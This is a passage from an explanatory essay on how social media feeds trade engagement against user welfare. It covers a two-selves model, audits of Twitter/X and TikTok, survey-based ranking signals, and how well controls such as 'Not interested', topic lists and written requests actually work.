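One mathematical model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight to the next without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep them there.

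| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | Value | What an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested |
| $W$ | Outside option | What the user could gain in the same time by doing something else |
| $q$ | Span | The chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| $p$ | Moreishness | The chance that an item pulls the impulsive self on to the next one |

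The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that, the user would like to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which is another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Each of these extra items costs the user $W$ and gives nothing back. The average session length $T$ and the user's average welfare $S$ are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

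If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero.

A hypothetical user with $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$ wants five items per session and gains 2 from each, so a feed with no moreishness is worth 10 per session to them. The table shows what happens as the platform makes the feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness | Unwanted items per session | Session length | User's welfare |
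|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | None, because the user quits | 0 | 0 |

A platform trying to maximise session length would stop at a moreishness of about 0.91, where sessions average 15 items and the user gains nothing from them. If moreishness went any higher, the user would leave for good. The platform would see engagement rise with every change until one of its most engaged users suddenly deleted the app.

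The company cannot detect this from session length alone. Suppose sessions double from five items to ten. If the platform has found material that interests the user for longer, raising $q$ to 0.9, welfare has doubled to 20. If it has instead raised moreishness to 0.83, welfare has halved to 5.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping items are often better. If a moreishness of 0.5 came with a value of 3.5 instead of 3, the user's welfare would be 11.5, higher than with no moreishness. Engagement can also be a poor guide to welfare when users aren't acting impulsively. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest for twice as long as a single good one, but if each part is worth only 1.5, the user gains 5 from ten videos when they could have gained 10 from five.

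### What the model assumes

The platform in the model aims to make its users happy, and fails only because it can observe how long they stay but not how much they benefit. Real platforms also earn money from advertising, which gives them another reason to prefer long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this incentive out to show that good intentions would not be enough. Real platforms also record far more than session length, which could help them distinguish long sessions that benefit users from those that don't.

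Another assumption is that users can accurately predict how much they will gain from a visit. This limits the harm, since nobody in the model keeps opening an app that makes them worse off on average. People who overestimate their self-control might do that, so the model may understate the harm to them.

In the model, items are independent draws from an unchanging pool, and past use doesn't make later cravings stronger, as it would in a model of addiction. The reflective self loses interest all at once, but letting interest fade gradually gives similar results.

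The model's most debatable assumption is that only the reflective self's gains count as welfare. If the user laughs at nine silly clips after the reflective self has had enough, each clip counts as a loss in the model.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives nearly the best result for users when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a real service meets these conditions, so they suggest asking users. A platform could compare how long people wanted to stay with how long they stayed. It should not simply try to minimise the difference, though, because a person who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

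### What Twitter users said about their tweets

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this question with 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed, without displaying them, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed participants all the tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

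| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with the chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users want to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |

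Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit doesn't show that engagement-based ranking generally gives people things they dislike. The exception was political tweets, where the algorithm's choices were angrier and more hostile than the newest tweets from followed accounts, and users wanted them less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, even though, at least for politics, users said they preferred the tweets in the chronological one.

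Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", and kept each person's top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed.

Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced hostility almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Users who get what they ask for may therefore see less of the people they disagree with and just as many insults about them. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one partly avoided this problem, greatly reducing hostility without showing people more from their own side.

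Nobody used the third feed, and it was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), points to a possible reason for the gap. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They asked the users how important they considered 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify which of these each post expressed. They then correlated each user's ranking of the values with how prominent the values were in the posts, on a scale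 where 1 means that the user's most important values are also the most prominent and −1 means the reverse.

Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

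People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no such correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply in order to disagree. X gave replies far more weight than likes, so a user who argues with posts they find offensive might be shown more of them and argue again.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Epstein and colleagues analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. About 7% were replies, which suggests around 65 replies. They also say the cause still needs experimental testing. If the explanation is right, some of the gap comes from which engagement signals a platform rewards, and X may have narrowed it when it later reduced the weight of replies relative to likes.

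### News people click on and videos they put up with

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, looked at the same gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they would want similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but had not engaged with such posts any more than with low-quality ones.

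The two tasks probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers told people to act instinctively in the first, against a visible timer, and to deliberate in the second. They counted someone as having a gap if the person engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of post no more than one coin, only slightly less than the 1.25 coins per post of an even split. They also excluded the four people without a gap, because they wanted to interview people who had one, so the final sample of 20 can help explain the gap but cannot show how common it is.

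In the interviews, participants chose from 15 posts to arrange a feed for one of three invented people. They mostly put trustworthy sources at the top, and they mixed political viewpoints about as much as a feed ranked by total engagement did. This result is more encouraging than the one-sided feed in the Twitter audit, but people may be more willing to choose a balanced feed for somebody else than to read one themselves.

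Four participants produced something close to the engagement-based feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning like a company that wanted to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know American news outlets well enough to recognise a trustworthy feed, so they picked attention-grabbing posts instead. If a platform had asked these two to rate individual posts, their answers would not have reflected their wish for reliable news.

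Some engagement reflects neither a considered preference nor a strong impulse. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "tolerance" for cases where a user gives a promising-looking video a chance and finds it a waste of time. Most systems log this as a success because the user clicked. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents described tolerance as a recurring source of frustration and wasted time.

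The researchers then looked for signs of tolerance in the logs of shopping and video services, such as clicking on a product without buying it or watching only a little of a video. People who showed more of these signs tended to be less active. This is only a correlation, and a click without a purchase could be ordinary comparison shopping. There is better evidence from a live experiment on a large video platform, where the share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67% when the system stopped treating these signals as straightforward interest. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may return out of habit, so the result is stronger evidence that counting these signals that way was bad for the company than that users were happier after the change.

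### How survey answers can enter the score

A platform can't ask users about every post, but it can ask about a few and predict their answers for the rest. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *USM* how TikTok does this. The app places short surveys between videos. One asks whether the user liked a video they just watched, and another asks whether it was suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. Engineers train a model on the answers to estimate how any user would respond to these surveys about any video. TikTok adds these estimates to the ranking score, each with its own weight, alongside predicted likes and shares.

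In the earlier example of a friend's photo and an argument between strangers, the weighted sum of predicted likes and comments gave the photo 0.30 and the argument 0.65. Suppose users rate posts from 0 to 1 for being worth seeing, and the model predicts 0.8 for the photo and 0.3 for the argument. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the survey term, the photo ranks first if

$$0.30 + 0.8\lambda > 0.65 + 0.3\lambda$$

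which is true when $\lambda$ is above 0.7.

| Post | Engagement score | Predicted rating | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.7 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Argument | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

If survey responses had a weight of 0.1, the platform could truthfully say that it uses user surveys to rank posts, but the argument would still rank first by a wide margin. People therefore need to know the weight to judge whether surveys matter.

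TikTok has used its surveys mainly to catch bad videos. After it launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers that a video was inappropriate by 2.06%. The changes are modest, as one might expect when most of the score still comes from engagement.

Facebook Reels surveys users with a more positive question, "How well does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a five-point scale (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the resulting model recommends more niche, high-quality videos and has increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports similar gains, along with less exposure to low-quality content, from adding a survey-based signal to the last stage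 of ranking on a social platform.

The wording of the question limits what such a model can learn. A man trying to give up gambling could honestly answer that a betting video matches his interests very well. To find out that he would rather not see it, Meta would have to ask whether the video was worth his time or whether he wants more like it.

Surveys can raise retention, which is good for users because it gives companies a commercial reason to use surveys. But that incentive may also determine which surveys they use. If adding a survey question made people happier but they also went to bed earlier, a company that judges changes by time spent would see the question as a failure.

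### The case for engagement signals

The most obvious advantage of engagement signals is their abundance. A regular TikTok user might watch half a million videos in four years. If TikTok asked about one in a thousand of them and the user answered a tenth of the time, it would have 50 answers, which is far too few to learn what that person thinks of cookery, football and local news separately.

Meta (2026) calls its survey feedback "extremely sparse" and compensates by feeding its existing engagement predictions into the survey model. The model can then learn, for example, that people who watch a certain kind of video to the end usually say it suits them. This lets Meta infer more from a small number of answers, but it works less well for the people who most need the survey, those whose behaviour is an unusually poor guide to what they value.

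People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Suppose TikTok shows a survey about the friend's photo to 1,000 people who are keen on surveys, of whom 20% answer, and 1,000 who are reluctant, of whom 2% answer. If 90% of the keen group and 70% of the reluctant group think the photo is worth seeing, the platform receives 194 favourable answers out of 220, or 88%, while the figure for all 2,000 people is 80%.

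Yu and colleagues correct for this with the same weighting that can adjust for unequal opt-in rates, using a second model to predict how likely each user is to answer a survey. In the example, each answer from a keen user would count as 5 people and each answer from a reluctant user as 50, which brings the estimate back to 80%. TikTok's results improved most where people seldom answer. In the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of a response, the first model ranked a disliked video above one the user didn't dislike about 86% of the time, up from 71%. Guessing would give 50%.

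However, the researchers could measure this only with the answers they received. As with opt-ins, they cannot use the weighting to learn how people who never answer differ from the rest. Yu and colleagues also note that some people may press buttons at random to dismiss the survey, which this weighting doesn't fix.

People may report ideals they don't live by, and better data cannot remove this objection to relying on what they say. Someone can tell a survey they want more science documentaries without giving anything up, but watching one takes an hour they could have spent on something else. This is partly why economists have usually trusted choices over statements. A feed based strictly on survey answers could be worthy but dull, and users could soon abandon it.

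People can sincerely hold an ideal that they fail to live up to. In the field experiment with optional daily app limits, 78% of participants set limits that constrained them and were still using them in the final weeks, without being paid to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. These participants accepted a restriction to get what they said they wanted, and that choice is also a revealed preference, made in advance. The experiment was about how long people use their phones, so it is weaker evidence about which posts they want to see.

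Users may also idealise less when asked about particular posts than when asked about their tastes in general. A user who has just watched a documentary knows whether it was boring. No serious proposal would discard engagement altogether. Milli and colleagues want platforms to give stated preferences more weight but keep using engagement, because it remains a valuable sign of interest. In the photo example, the two posts' engagement scores still count even when the survey term decides the order.

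### Which preferences should count

Better measurement cannot settle which of a person's conflicting preferences a feed should serve. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown approaches this question through authenticity, or being true to oneself. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people have spontaneously, and second-order desires, which they endorse on reflection. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. On Frankfurt's account, a smoker who gives in is failing to be himself, even if he gives in every day.

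Behaviour alone doesn't show which kind of desire a person is acting on. Brown imagines skipping one video and watching another for twelve seconds. He might enjoy such videos and want more, or he might have watched only because it was eye-catching, hated it, or looked up because his spouse was talking. The log would be the same in each case. Brown concludes that systems built on such signals work against second-order desires by design.

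That conclusion applies best to passive signals such as watch time, which users can produce without deciding anything. It seems too strong as a claim about all engagement signals, because following an account or saving a recipe usually involves a decision, and Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts fitted people's stated values fairly well.

Giving reflective preferences priority is attractive because they are the ones people would use to plan their lives. Doing so also explains why a user can complain about a feed that gave them exactly what they clicked on. But reflection can go wrong too, as when people have absorbed a belief that all light entertainment is a waste of time and would be happier if they ignored that belief. Brown also accepts that people form some preferences only when somebody asks about them, so a survey answer may express a preference that didn't exist before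 the question.

Recommendations that users didn't ask for may also help them discover what they want. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". She probably wouldn't have requested either, so if those services had relied only on her stated preferences, she might have learned less about what she wanted.

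Such discoveries can also be false. Brown gives the hypothetical example of Farah, a progressive Muslim in London who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and begins to avoid her relatives, but the system chose the posts mostly because of her neighbourhood. An explanation of why the posts appeared would have prevented her mistake.

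His solution is to let the system make suggestions based on behaviour, but have it tell users what it has detected and ask whether they want more of it. House could then have said yes, and someone who had only been curious could have said no. This seems right for most subjects, since behaviour is a good source of possible interests and users are better placed to judge them. Sexuality is an awkward example, though, because a parent or colleague might see the question on the user's screen.

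Even a carefully considered preference establishes only what is good for the user. Someone may decide, after careful thought, to read only attacks on the other political party, as some participants in the Twitter audit perhaps did. A platform could respect that preference and still have reasons to limit hostile posts for the sake of everyone else.

### Whether choosing a personalised feed endorses its objective

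Users can now turn personalisation off, but this setting controls the data a feed uses rather than the objective it is optimised for. Even setting aside the effect of the default, a platform therefore can't dismiss the gap between engagement and what users say they want by pointing out that most of them leave personalisation on.

| | Ranks by predicted or past engagement | Ranks by survey answers |
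|---|---|---|
| **Uses a profile of the user** | A typical "For you" feed | Posts this user is likely to call worth seeing |
| **Uses no profile** | The most-watched videos in the country | The videos that viewers rated highest |

The usual setting turns personalisation on or off, and sometimes switches users to a chronological feed, which ranks by neither engagement nor stated preferences. It doesn't let users keep their profile and have recommendations ranked by what they say they want instead of by engagement. A user who likes recommendations suited to their tastes, but wants the system to pay less attention to what makes them angry, therefore has no setting to choose.

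In the two-selves model, a user's choice between feeds shows only which of the available feeds is worth more to them. Suppose that a following-only feed would be worth 4 per session to the invented user, and that the personalised feed, with a moreishness of 0.8, would be worth 6. The user sensibly chooses the personalised feed, although four of its nine items are unwanted. A version with no moreishness would be worth 10 and take up only five items' worth of their time, but the platform doesn't offer it.

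People also can't endorse an objective without some idea of what it is. Those who choose "For you" rarely know how much weight the platform gives a reply compared with a like, and the platform can change those weights without notice. Kim's participants generally understood that feeds follow engagement, but one described liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many similar ones, which suggests that knowing this doesn't prepare people for the result.

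Some users would endorse the objective if asked. Someone who opens TikTok only for entertainment may be happy for it to maximise watch time, and their choice of feed would then be a considered preference. To find out how many people feel this way, a platform would have to offer two personalised feeds based on the same profile, one ranked mainly by engagement and the other mainly by what users say is worth seeing, and describe both honestly. Cooper and Chapman go further and recommend that platforms optimise for users' long-term, deliberate preferences by default, especially when they also offer other options. A user who then switched to the engagement-based feed would be endorsing its objective much more clearly than anyone does today by leaving personalisation on.

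## How well controls inside a personalised feed work

Users who want to keep a personalised feed but change what it shows them have to use the controls inside it, such as a "Not interested" button, a list of topics or a box for written requests. These controls all send explicit signals, but their effects can differ a lot depending on how the system uses those signals.

### What pressing "Not interested" can do

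The strongest option is a filter, such as X's muted words. It removes matching posts before ranking, so they stay out of the feed even if the system predicts high engagement. But a filter depends on accurate matching. One that looks for the word "betting" would miss a video about "parlays", a type of combined bet, and would remove a news report on a betting scandal.

A platform can instead use the signal as a term in the score. In October 2022, Meta introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons (*New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*), which it has since renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quotes Facebook's explanation that "Show more" temporarily raises the ranking score of a post and others like it, while "Show less" temporarily lowers it. A post can still come first after its score is lowered. In the earlier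 example, the argument scored 0.65 and the friend's photo 0.30. A penalty of 0.2 would leave the argument ahead, at 0.45, while a penalty of 0.4 would put it behind, at 0.25.

According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, pressing "Not interested" on an Instagram post stops posts from its author, and the system "will attempt to demote similar content". The user may therefore still see posts on the same subject from other authors.

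The weakest option is to treat the press as one more piece of evidence about the user's interests, which later behaviour can outweigh. Suppose a system gives a user's interest in betting videos a value of 0.8. Pressing "Not interested" cuts it to 0.2, and each later partial watch adds 0.05. After $n$ partial watches, the value is

$$v_n = 0.2 + 0.05n$$

and it is back at 0.8 after twelve. A partial watch might be only the few seconds that someone takes to recognise a video and decide to skip it. At five a day, the old value would return within three days, and the user would probably conclude that the button had worked briefly and then broken. To keep the value from rising above 0.4, they would have to press the button again after every fourth partial watch. The recovery may also speed up as it goes on, because a higher value brings more betting videos and more chances to watch part of one.

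Explicit feedback is easily outnumbered by the other signals a recommender uses. Meta (2022) explained that "Show more" and "Show less" produce fewer examples than likes and other interactions, which generate billions, and that its algorithms already use thousands of signals. Users cannot tell whether a button filters out posts, ranks them lower or only gives the system more evidence about their preferences, since all three change the feed at first.

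### An audit of TikTok's button

The best recent test comes from Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They ran automated TikTok accounts on simulated Android phones, each imitating a user interested in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the "For You" page, watching those on its topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. A language model classified the videos as on or off topic, and its labels matched those of human raters about 94% to 96% of the time.

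The feeds adapted quickly. Videos on the topic made up 44.5% of the 200 videos for cooking and betting each, and 38% for fitness. On accounts that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for betting and fitness.

The researchers then needed several accounts with the same viewing history so that they could treat each one differently. They recorded the viewing data that the trained account had sent to TikTok and sent it again on behalf of new accounts. These clones received about as many videos on the topic as the original, which suggests that the copying worked.

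In a first test, six clones of a cooking account went through another 200 videos each, two for each kind of behaviour:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share by almost half, and "Not interested" cut it by 84%, to a level that the researchers could not distinguish from an account with no history. The "Not interested" result is more impressive because those accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed the effect of watching, which would normally have brought more cooking videos. Each account needed only about ten presses, since a share of 4.75% is nine or ten videos out of 200.

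Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. After 200 videos, one skipping account and one pressing account continued as before, while another of each kind went back to watching videos on the topic. They counted a "relapse" if the account that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than the one that continued.

| Topic | Runs in which pressing worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing |
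|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Not interested" therefore gave more lasting protection than skipping, with five relapses in 15 runs compared with 11. But the accounts that relapsed had both stopped pressing the button and started watching the topic again. No account stopped pressing the button and kept skipping, so the audit cannot show whether the button's effect fades by itself. It does show that later viewing can override the button, as in the example of the interest value.

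Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the person. Somebody who watches cooking videos again may well want more of them, but a person trying to stop gambling may have watched betting videos on one bad evening without wanting more. Betting relapsed least, which is somewhat reassuring, though this may be because betting videos are rare on TikTok and these accounts had few chances to start watching them again.

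Real users are likely to get weaker results. The automated accounts engaged with only one topic and rejected every video they recognised as being about it, while a person might press the button twice and give up. A person would also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. On the other hand, a person would probably find something else to watch, which would help push the unwanted topic out of the feed. Kaplan and colleagues add that a reduction can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect from a button with that name.

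An older study, published by the Mozilla Foundation in 2022, found weaker results among real YouTube users. It used data from more than 22,000 volunteers and found that "Not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel", which works more like a filter, prevented 43%. YouTube may have changed its system since then, and the two studies measured success differently, so the figures don't show that TikTok's button is better.

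### Topic lists and written requests

Newer controls let users correct the interests a system has inferred about them, without waiting for an unwanted video to appear. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025) describes a panel where people can add or remove interests and see sample videos for each one. The samples are useful because a label such as "fitness" could cover both marathon training and extreme dieting.

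*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that the feature now also covers Instagram's main feed and Explore page. It adds that TikTok offers both topic controls and keyword filters. TikTok says the topic controls do not remove a subject entirely, so a user who turns a topic all the way down should expect to see less of it but still some.

Facebook went further on 13 October 2026 by letting users edit the list of interests it has inferred from their activity and tell a chatbot what they want to see (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The controls apply to the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says that recommendations respond immediately. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. This could fix a basic weakness of the "Not interested" button, which doesn't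 record whether the person objected to the subject, the author or the tone.

A written request isn't necessarily binding, even when it is very specific. Trattner notes that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, so writing "no more betting videos" gives the system strong evidence about a user's interests but may not filter out every such video.

Requests for more of something can also expire. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. After that, the user's behaviour determines whether the interest stays prominent. Suppose a user's viewing has given football a value of 0.6 and science documentaries 0.3, and each further documentary they watch adds 0.05. Adding documentaries as an interest temporarily raises their value by 0.4, which puts them ahead of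 football at 0.7. When the extra weight ends, they fall behind again unless the user has watched more than six in the meantime.

Threads, Meta's text-based social network, has a similar feature with a stated time limit. Meta (2026) explains that users write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and say what they want to see more or less of, and the system adjusts their feed for three days. This suits someone who wants to follow a tennis tournament better than someone who wants fewer posts about pregnancy after a miscarriage, who would have to repeat the request publicly every three days. Meta's *User Control* also lists custom feeds on Threads, which show posts about chosen topics or from chosen people and may be better for lasting interests.

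Facebook's written controls are less than two months old, and no outside researchers seem to have tested them yet.

### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading everything they can find about a serious illness because a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing stories about the illness. If this person tells the system to stop and then lingers on another frightening headline, the system has to give priority to one of two conflicting signals.

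Letting behaviour override a user's earlier instructions can be sensible. People forget old instructions, and their preferences change. Someone who removed wedding videos after a break-up may be planning a wedding two years later. The system may also have applied the request too broadly. A football fan who asks for less football after a bad defeat may only want to avoid highlights of that match. If they keep reading transfer news, the system can use that to correct the mistake.

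But the later viewing is often what the person wanted the instruction to overrule. In the model of two selves, the reflective self gives the instruction and the impulsive self watches the next betting video. If a dozen partial watches can cancel the instruction, the system favours the impulsive self, even if nobody designed it to.

Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while the effect of a softer request to "show less" can adapt to later behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects.

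One way to implement this is to treat the instruction as a ceiling. If $b$ is the value that the system infers from behaviour and $c$ is the limit set by the user, the feed would use

$$v = \min(b, c)$$

In the betting example, $c$ is 0.2. Twelve partial watches would still raise $b$ to 0.8, but the feed would keep using 0.2. When the limit expired, the value the feed uses would jump to 0.8. To prevent this, the platform would have to ignore what it had learned about the topic in the meantime, or ask the user whether to extend the limit.

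The ceiling also needs an exception for people who change their minds. Deliberate actions, such as searching for the topic or following an account devoted to it, are much better evidence of a change of mind than watch time. These actions are still imperfect evidence, because a person with a gambling problem may also search for betting videos. A platform could show the search results but leave recommendations unchanged, so that people could find what they want without bringing the topic back into their feed.

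Requests to remove a topic seem to deserve more protection from being overridden by the system than requests to add one. A user can still search for a topic that is wrongly kept out, but they have to see a topic that is wrongly brought back before they can object. Continuing to show a topic the user asked for but no longer wants mostly wastes space. If someone who asked for documentaries has skipped forty in a row, it seems reasonable to show fewer of them, or at least to ask.

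Outsiders could check what platforms do now. Trattner suggests testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. Researchers could use the cloning method from the TikTok audit, sending an instruction from only one of two identical accounts, then giving both the same viewing and seeing how long their feeds stayed different.

### Feeds built through an interview

A system can follow an instruction exactly and still produce a bad feed if the instruction leaves out something important. A request for "funny posts" doesn't specify how much sarcasm the person wants, and they may not have thought about it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the articulation gap and tests whether an interview can close it.

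Four hundred people first wrote a description of a feed they would like on Bluesky. A language model then interviewed a randomly chosen group of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and what would make a post useful or unwelcome. It also suggested possibilities and raised awkward cases they might have overlooked. The system turned the answers into a written description and used it to select and rank real Bluesky posts.

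In this group, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the feed from their own first description, and 23% had no preference. Participants also rated more posts in the interview feed as wanted and fewer as unwanted. The preference for the interview feed was strongest among those whose first description left out their more specific or unusual wishes.

The interview always came second, so people might have done better because they had more time to think. But the other participants, who revised their descriptions by hand using guidance similar to the interviewer's instructions, were almost evenly split between preferring the old feed and the new one. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the interviewer's questions.

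The result is encouraging, but more than half of the people interviewed did not prefer the new feed. Both feeds also came from written descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show whether anyone would choose the interview feed over a "For you" feed based on years of their behaviour. A preference between two sets of posts also doesn't show whether people would still be using the feed a month later, after their interests had changed.

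### Sliders in a news recommender

Another way to avoid the articulation gap is to use sliders that show people the system's current estimate of their preferences and let them adjust it. For *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024), Liu, Shivaram and colleagues built a recommender for US political news with two sliders for each of 11 topics. One set how much news the user wanted on the topic, and the other set the political stance of that news, from strongly liberal (−2) to strongly conservative (+2).

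The study took place in late 2021 with 102 American voters recruited online, all of whom had passed a short test of political knowledge. Half could only vote articles up or down, while the rest could also use the sliders. Everyone first answered questions about their politics, which the system used to choose its initial settings, and then voted on 30 articles in a session of about an hour.

The sliders had real power over the ranking, which combined them with a model trained on the user's votes:

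$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{predicted up-vote} + 0.6 \times \frac{\text{interest match} + \text{stance match}}{2}$$

For example, an article with a 90% chance of an up-vote and matches of 0.2 would score 0.48, while one with a 40% chance and matches of 0.8 would score 0.64 and rank higher. What users stated could therefore outweigh what the model had learned from them.

Liu and colleagues measured how extreme each feed was by the average distance of its top 200 articles from the political centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows how this changed during the session. The middle two figures for the group without sliders were calculated from the reported differences between the groups.

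| How extreme the feed was at the start | Change with sliders | Change with votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Least extreme third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | about −0.12 |
| Most extreme third | −0.40 | about −0.01 |
| All users | −0.20 | −0.08 |

People with sliders mostly moved away from the extremes, but those who started nearest the centre tended to move outwards. One would expect this from a control that works, since users wanted different things. Such controls may therefore not make everybody's news more moderate.

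The evidence is weak, however. Each third contained only 34 people, split between the two groups. The difference across all users was not statistically significant, and no difference between the groups would pass the stricter threshold the researchers calculated to account for testing several outcomes.

Feeds also became less politically diverse, by almost the same amount with sliders as without. Part of the reason may be that the stance slider set the feed's average stance. A feed that is half strongly liberal and half strongly conservative has an average of zero, and so does one that contains only centrist articles. On the study's 0-to-1 diversity scale, the first would score 0.43 and the second 0. Users who wanted to read both sides had no slider for that, and moving the stance slider to the centre would give them more centrist articles instead of a wider range.

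The sliders did make users more aware that their recommendations lacked diversity, which is useful even to people who then leave the settings alone.

### How these controls compare with an off switch

An off switch and the controls inside a feed suit different complaints.

| Control | Effort | Precision | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off setting | One choice, if the platform remembers it | Affects every topic at once | Lasts until the user changes it, unless the platform resets it |
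| "Not interested" | A press for each unwanted post | One post or author, plus whatever the system considers similar | Later viewing can outweigh it |
| Topic list or written request | A minute or so, and again if it expires | A topic, or a detailed description | Three days on Threads; a limited period for added interests on Facebook |
| Feed built through an interview | A longer conversation | Topics, tone and purpose | Could last until the user revises the description |

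Someone who wants to avoid a single subject has good reason to prefer a control inside the feed, because switching off personalisation would also remove the recommendations they like. But if limiting one topic takes about ten presses per 200 videos, as it did in the TikTok test, limiting five might take nearer fifty, so someone who dislikes most of their recommendations would find it far less work to switch off personalisation.

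The newer controls do worst on durability. An off switch can be badly designed, as the Dutch case against Meta showed, but it is clear what keeping the user's choice would mean. That is harder to define for a request such as "less depressing news", because the system has to interpret those words again for every new article.

These controls also don't limit profiling, and may add to it. To block betting videos, a user has to tell the platform that betting is a sensitive subject for them, and a written explanation may reveal much more than pressing a button. A rule that stopped platforms from using such requests for advertising would make it safer for users to be honest.

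### Whether people will use them

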